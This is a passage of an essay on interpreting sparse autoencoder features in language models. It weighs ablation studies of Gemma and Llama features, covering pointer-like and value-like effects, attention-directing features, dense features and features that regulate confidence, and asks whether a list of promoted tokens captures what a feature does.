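Harding's definition of a mistake assumes that later layers process the activations in the usual way, but they might not on a strange input. An under-trained token can produce a combination of directions that rarely or never occurred in training, and neurons with thresholds may respond to it unpredictably. A feature would still add the same vector per unit of activation, but that vector might not have its usual effect. The first and third steps of the test would then give different results, and the difference would not show whether the description was wrong or the later layers had processed the activations unusually.

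Activating the unfamiliar-name features on the question about Michael Jordan didn't produce a refusal, which is some direct evidence that context can override a feature. A feature's effects also vary on inputs that the model handles well. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ablated the same features across many contexts and found that few had a consistent effect on the logits. A different effect on an odd input is therefore weak evidence of a malfunction unless the difference exceeds this ordinary variation. It is plausible that under-trained tokens and adversarial inputs make effects vary more, but these experiments did not test that.

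Philosophers also disagree about whether unusual inputs can produce misrepresentation. Harding notes that some would not call it misrepresentation when the upstream part works normally and only the environment has changed. On that view, a model that activates an irrelevant feature on a token absent from its training data has not misrepresented that token. Obscure names are easier to judge, because training text contains many of them and later layers have been trained to process them.

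## Whether one output direction captures what a feature does

Ablating a feature always changes the residual stream along the feature's output direction, and only the size of the change depends on the context. But if the autoencoder is halfway through the model, the later layers still process that change, and its effect on the logits can differ between contexts.

Attention makes a feature's effect on the logits depend on other tokens. Suppose a later attention head uses the feature's output to find the previous occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it. The feature then raises the logit of "apple" in a text where "apple" followed, and of "car" in a text where "car" did, though its output direction need not favour either word. The same output can also activate an MLP neuron in one context and leave it below its threshold in another, and the final normalisation scales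 the output by an amount that depends on the rest of the residual stream.

### Ablating one feature in many contexts

Hoang and colleagues measured this variation in Gemma-2-2B, using autoencoders with about 65,000 features on the residual stream after layer 12. They compared three designs. A ReLU autoencoder uses a penalty to keep activations sparse, while a TopK autoencoder keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations. A Matryoshka Batch TopK autoencoder applies that limit across a batch of tokens and also trains smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one.

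For each context c, they ran the later layers on the full reconstruction and again on the reconstruction without the feature. The removal effect is

Δ(c) = logits without the feature − logits with the feature

Both runs start from the reconstruction, so the effect doesn't include the autoencoder's error. A negative entry in Δ means the feature had been supporting that token.

To compare contexts, they scale each Δ to length 1, which leaves only its direction v, and average the cosines over all pairs of contexts:

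C = average of v(a) · v(b) over all pairs of different contexts a and b

C is 1 if removing the feature always moves the logits in the same direction, and near 0 if the directions are unrelated. For example, with a vocabulary of just "apple" and "car", removing the copying feature might change the two logits by (−3, 0) in one text, (−2, 0) in another and (0, −4) in a third. The cosines of the three pairs would be 1, 0 and 0, so C, their mean, would be 0.33. If the changes were (−4, 0), (−4, −1) and (−4, −3), C would be 0.90. Hoang and colleagues say that a feature has a single direction of effect only if C is at least 0.80.

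A low C can have several causes. For example, if a feature pushes the logits one way in half of the contexts and exactly the opposite way in the rest, C is slightly below zero, even though every effect lies on one line. The researchers therefore also tested for opposite directions on a line, for a few distinct directions, and for a space of up to eight dimensions that contains most of the variation. They kept at most 64 contexts per feature and excluded features with fewer than eight.

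### Values and pointers

The paper borrows a distinction from programming. A value-like feature represents fixed information, such as Paris. A pointer-like feature supports an operation on whatever the context supplies, such as copying a word. Hoang and colleagues used five tasks to find features of both kinds:

| Task | What the model has to do | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Literal Sequence Copying | Repeat the word that followed an earlier run of random words | Pointer-like |
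| Word Content | Give the label that the prompt assigns to a pair of words, such as "find" for "produce" and "smell" | Pointer-like |
| PrOntoQA | Apply a rule with invented words, such as "Every storpist is a stopin" | Pointer-like |
| Token Translation | Translate a word after some examples, such as "apple" to "Apfel" | Mixed |
| RAVEL | Name the country of a city, such as France for Paris | Value-like |

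For every task except RAVEL, they built 50,000 prompts that the model answered correctly and kept the features that were active at the last token in at least 90% of the prompts. This left 4 to 78 features for each combination of task and autoencoder. For RAVEL, they used an existing method that learns which features to swap between two prompts so that, for example, the model places Paris in Japan but still gets its language and continent right. This method selected thousands of features from each autoencoder.

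The tasks depend heavily on the small pointer-like sets. Ablating all nine TopK features for Word Content reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating nine other features that were active about as often and as strongly reduced it only to 93.6% on average over 20 control runs. Across all 12 combinations of task and autoencoder, ablating the selected features lowered accuracy by 4 to 82 percentage points, and always by more than ablating the controls.

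These results apply to whole sets, so they don't show that each feature in a set is necessary. A feature that is active on nearly every prompt of a task also may not perform the operation. It could instead mark that an answer comes next, and removing it might hurt performance just as much. Some features recur across tasks. Based on the overlap the paper reports, four of the five TopK features for copying were also among the nine for Word Content. None of the features from these four tasks was in the RAVEL set for the same autoencoder.

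### How many features have one direction of effect

Hoang and colleagues then classified the effects of removing each feature. The table's pointer-like column combines the counts for the three autoencoders and includes the mixed translation task. A feature is counted once for each task for which it was selected.

| Removal effects | Pointer-like | Value-like, ReLU | Value-like, TopK | Value-like, Matryoshka |
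|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction | 1.3% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Opposite or several distinct directions | 0% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| A few dimensions | 1.3% | 14.0% | 36.3% | 30.3% |
| Diffuse | 31.0% | 24.1% | 23.7% | 25.8% |
| No class fits | 66.5% | 61.7% | 37.8% | 43.4% |
| Features classified | 239 | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |

Only 28 of nearly 10,900 entries have a single direction of effect. Value-like features are no more likely to have one than pointer-like features. The two kinds differ mainly in how often their effects stay within a few dimensions. Hoang and colleagues suggest that even a feature for France might not have a single direction, because removing it could raise the logits of other countries, shift the prediction towards another language or change the grammar, depending on the wording of the prompt.

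Part of the contrast follows from how the researchers chose the features. A feature that is active on nearly all copying prompts, whatever the answer, can hardly promote the right answer by promoting a fixed set of tokens. Hoang and colleagues describe pointer-like effects as mostly diffuse, based on the 80 entries that fit some class, 74 of which were diffuse. The other 159 entries fit no class, and the researchers warn against extending their claims to such cases. Those features still count against the idea that one direction describes the effect, because they failed the test for a single direction.

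The test may also be stricter than a useful description requires, because C gives every token in the vocabulary the same weight. Suppose removing a feature always lowers the logit of "France" by 3, and also changes each of Gemma's 256,000 logits by about 0.01, up or down at random. The tiny changes hardly affect any probability, but together they form a vector of length 5, and C falls to about 0.26. Someone using the feature would still say it reliably promotes "France".

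Liu and Deng found that ablating features with coherent promoted tokens changes the logit of the top token, but they tested each feature on only one text. C answers a different question, so neither paper establishes whether a feature consistently affects its most promoted token.

The results come from one model, one layer and features selected for particular tasks. Layer 12 is also near the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B, where Arad and colleagues found promoted tokens least informative about steering. Much less processing follows features in the last layers, so they should vary less, but Hoang and colleagues didn't test them.

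### Features that direct attention

Some features may matter mainly because they change where the model attends. At each position, an attention head computes a query vector from the residual stream, and compares it with a key vector for that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more information the head copies from the key's position. Liu and Deng estimate from the weights how a feature's output direction d contributes to both:

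q = Norm(d) W_Q

k = Norm(d) W_K

Here W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices of one head in the next layer. The match between feature i as a query and feature j as a key is

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √n

where n is the length of the query vector. Liu and Deng compute this score for every pair of features. They then apply a softmax, as though each feature's query had to divide its attention among the keys of all the features in the autoencoder.

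They call a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, ten keys receive more than 95% of its attention. A feature is a key hub if the ten queries that attend to it most give it, on average, more than 25% of their attention. Query specialists make up 54% of the features in Gemma-2-9B, 40% in Gemma-2-2B and 10% in Llama-3.1-8B. Key hubs make up 6%, 3% and 1%, respectively.

These shares depend heavily on the method. Lowering the query threshold from 95% to 50% doubles the share in Llama. The normalisation also treats each output direction as if it were the whole residual stream, which probably makes the simulated attention more concentrated than real attention. But the test compares each query with the whole dictionary, while a real query can match only the features active in one text. Liu and Deng think this difference could make their test too strict, especially for Llama, which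 has the larger dictionary.

Their ablations provide better evidence. They removed each query specialist at the token where it was most active and measured how much the relevant head's attention changed. The median KL divergence ranged from 0.01 to 0.25 across layers, typically about 100 times the value for a matched feature. Removing a key hub changed the attention it received from later tokens by about 0.001 on average, 9 to 37 times the change for matched features. The change is small partly because it is averaged over about 50 to 80 later positions. The paper reports only the absolute size of this change, so the medians don't show how often removing a hub had the expected effect of reducing attention to it.

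If the scores show that feature i matches the key of feature j, one could also describe feature i's role as making a head attend to positions where feature j is active. What the head then copies depends on the text at those positions, which could explain why pointer-like features have such varied effects on the logits. However, neither paper checks whether those features are query specialists.

A feature can both promote tokens and direct attention. In the Gemma models, features that promote a coherent set of tokens tend to have lower attention scores than other features, but the two groups overlap substantially. In the early layers of Llama, features that respond to a coherent set of input tokens can have higher scores than other features. A list of promoted tokens can therefore be accurate and still leave out part of what a feature does. Liu and Deng's scores are also incomplete, because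 they cover only the next attention layer, and a feature may affect attention in much later layers.

### Features that are active on much of the text

Dense features are another difficult case for both kinds of description. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) uses this term for features active on more than 10% of tokens. Because they respond to so much text, the passages that activate them may have little in common.

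Dense features seem to reflect information in the residual stream that is relevant at a large share of positions, rather than an accident of training. Sun and colleagues removed the directions of the dense features from the activations of Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of other features, the new autoencoder still learned dense ones.

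Many dense features come in pairs with nearly opposite encoder directions and nearly opposite output directions. This makes sense if the underlying quantity can be positive or negative, since a feature's activation can't be negative and the autoencoder therefore needs a separate feature for each sign.

Position in the text is one such quantity. Sun and colleagues measured the residual stream's projection onto each dense feature's output direction in 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each. They correlated this projection with the token's distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the text. They found features that track how far the token is into a sentence or paragraph, especially in the early layers. This information helps a model predict when a sentence will end, but a list of vocabulary tokens can't describe it.

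Other dense features seem to represent different concepts in different texts. In one article, feature 7541 in layer 12 was active on facts about casinos, while its opposite, feature 2009, was active on the search for a buyer. In another article, the same two features were active on health care and on a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model with pairs like this while it continued a text. A language model judged whether each continuation was closer to the earlier passages in that text where one feature had been active or to those where the other had been. For two of the pairs, when steering changed the verdict, the change was in the intended direction about 80% of the time.

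For the best-performing pairs, the judge found only 2% to 5% of the continuations unclear. When it compared them with activating passages from other texts, the share rose to between 53% and 80%. Sun and colleagues suggest that these features track whichever concept is active in the text. They can't rule out that each feature has one abstract meaning that is hard to put into words, such as the difference between a main topic and its background. Either way, a description based on one text would fail on the next, whether it came from activating passages or from the words that steering produced.

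Token lists do work for some dense features. In layer 25, the model's last, Sun and colleagues found that about a fifth of the dense features (21) promote or suppress large sets of tokens with the same first letter.

### Changing confidence without naming a token

The unembedding responds much more strongly to some directions in the residual stream than to others. Sun and colleagues used singular value decomposition to rank these directions by how much they change the logits, and looked at the ten that change them least. Only 0.4% of the features in layer 25 had encoder directions that lay substantially within the subspace these ten span, but these features included 40% of the dense features. They typically promote under-trained tokens, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", so the logit lens returns an uninformative list.

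A direction that the unembedding barely responds to can still affect the prediction through the final normalisation. Gemma 2 divides the stream vector x by its root mean square:

RMS(x) = √((x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²) / n)

This divisor includes every coordinate, even those that the unembedding ignores. Suppose the stream in the three-token example has a fourth coordinate of this kind, and leave aside the learned weights of the normalisation:

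| Stream vector | RMS | Logits of "New", "York", "the" | Probability of "New" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 1, 0) | 1.12 | 1.79, 0, 0.89 | 63% |
| (2, 0, 1, 4) | 2.29 | 0.87, 0, 0.44 | 48% |

A feature that writes only to the fourth coordinate does not directly change any token's score before normalisation. But it makes the vector longer, so normalisation shrinks the other coordinates. The tokens keep their order, but the top token's probability falls.

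Earlier work had found neurons that regulate confidence in this way, so Sun and colleagues tested whether the features do too. They removed the information along each feature's output direction and measured the entropy of the model's predictions, which is higher when the model is less certain. Removing some of the features changed the entropy much more than removing randomly chosen ones. For one pair, the ablation lowered the entropy, as removing the fourth coordinate would in the example. When they kept the divisor fixed at its original value, most of this change disappeared. Other features of the same kind had hardly any effect on entropy, so a feature's position in this part of the stream doesn't by itself establish its function.

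A confidence feature could also fail Hoang and colleagues' test while doing the same thing in every context. In the example, removing the fourth coordinate roughly doubles all three logits, so the removal effect points in the direction (2, 0, 1). If the stream in another text were (0, 2, 1, 4), the removal effect would point in the direction (0, 2, 1). The cosine between these directions is only 0.2, because the change in the logits depends on what the model already predicted. Scattered effects therefore don't show that a feature lacks a consistent function.

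### What an output description would have to include

The main argument for output descriptions still holds despite these findings, because a feature affects later layers only through its output direction. The findings do count against multiplying that direction by the unembedding and treating the resulting tokens as a full account of what the feature does. Someone who favours output descriptions can instead measure the feature's total effect and describe how it depends on the context.

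Averaging the total effect over many contexts, as TokenChange does, solves only part of the problem. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, is a recent method of this kind. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), it measures an activation's average causal effect on the model's eventual outputs. But if the effects in 64 contexts point in unrelated directions, their average is about one eighth as long as a typical single effect, and the tokens it favours may come from a few unrepresentative contexts.

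A better description would depend on the pattern of the feature's effects. If the effects stay within a few dimensions, the description could list what changes along each one and in which contexts. For the copying feature, it could state the operation, "promotes the word that followed the last occurrence of the current one". For a confidence feature, "makes the model less certain" may be enough. Descriptions of a function can be as short as a token list, but value-like features might need longer descriptions, since an effect with four or eight dimensions takes more explaining than a single theme.

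Such descriptions need far more computation than VocabProj, which requires no model runs. Testing every feature of one of Hoang and colleagues' autoencoders in 64 contexts would take about 4.2 million ablated runs through the later layers. The descriptions also depend on the corpus the contexts come from, while VocabProj doesn't use a corpus. If all the test prompts came from one task, a feature's measured effect could be as misleading as the BERT neurons that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied.

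The boundary between input and output descriptions also becomes less clear. "Promotes the word that followed the last occurrence" describes an effect, but one has to read the input to know which word it means. A description with enough conditions can also fit almost any collection of effects after the fact. To guard against this, a researcher could write the description from some contexts and use it to predict the logit changes in others before running the ablation. The functional description of the copying feature should predict "apple" in one text and "car" in another, while a fixed token list would predict the same words in both.

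It is hard to say how many features need this treatment. Hoang and colleagues studied a single layer, and Liu and Deng's attention scores depend on arbitrary thresholds. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense features they found, so the functions of the rest are still unknown.
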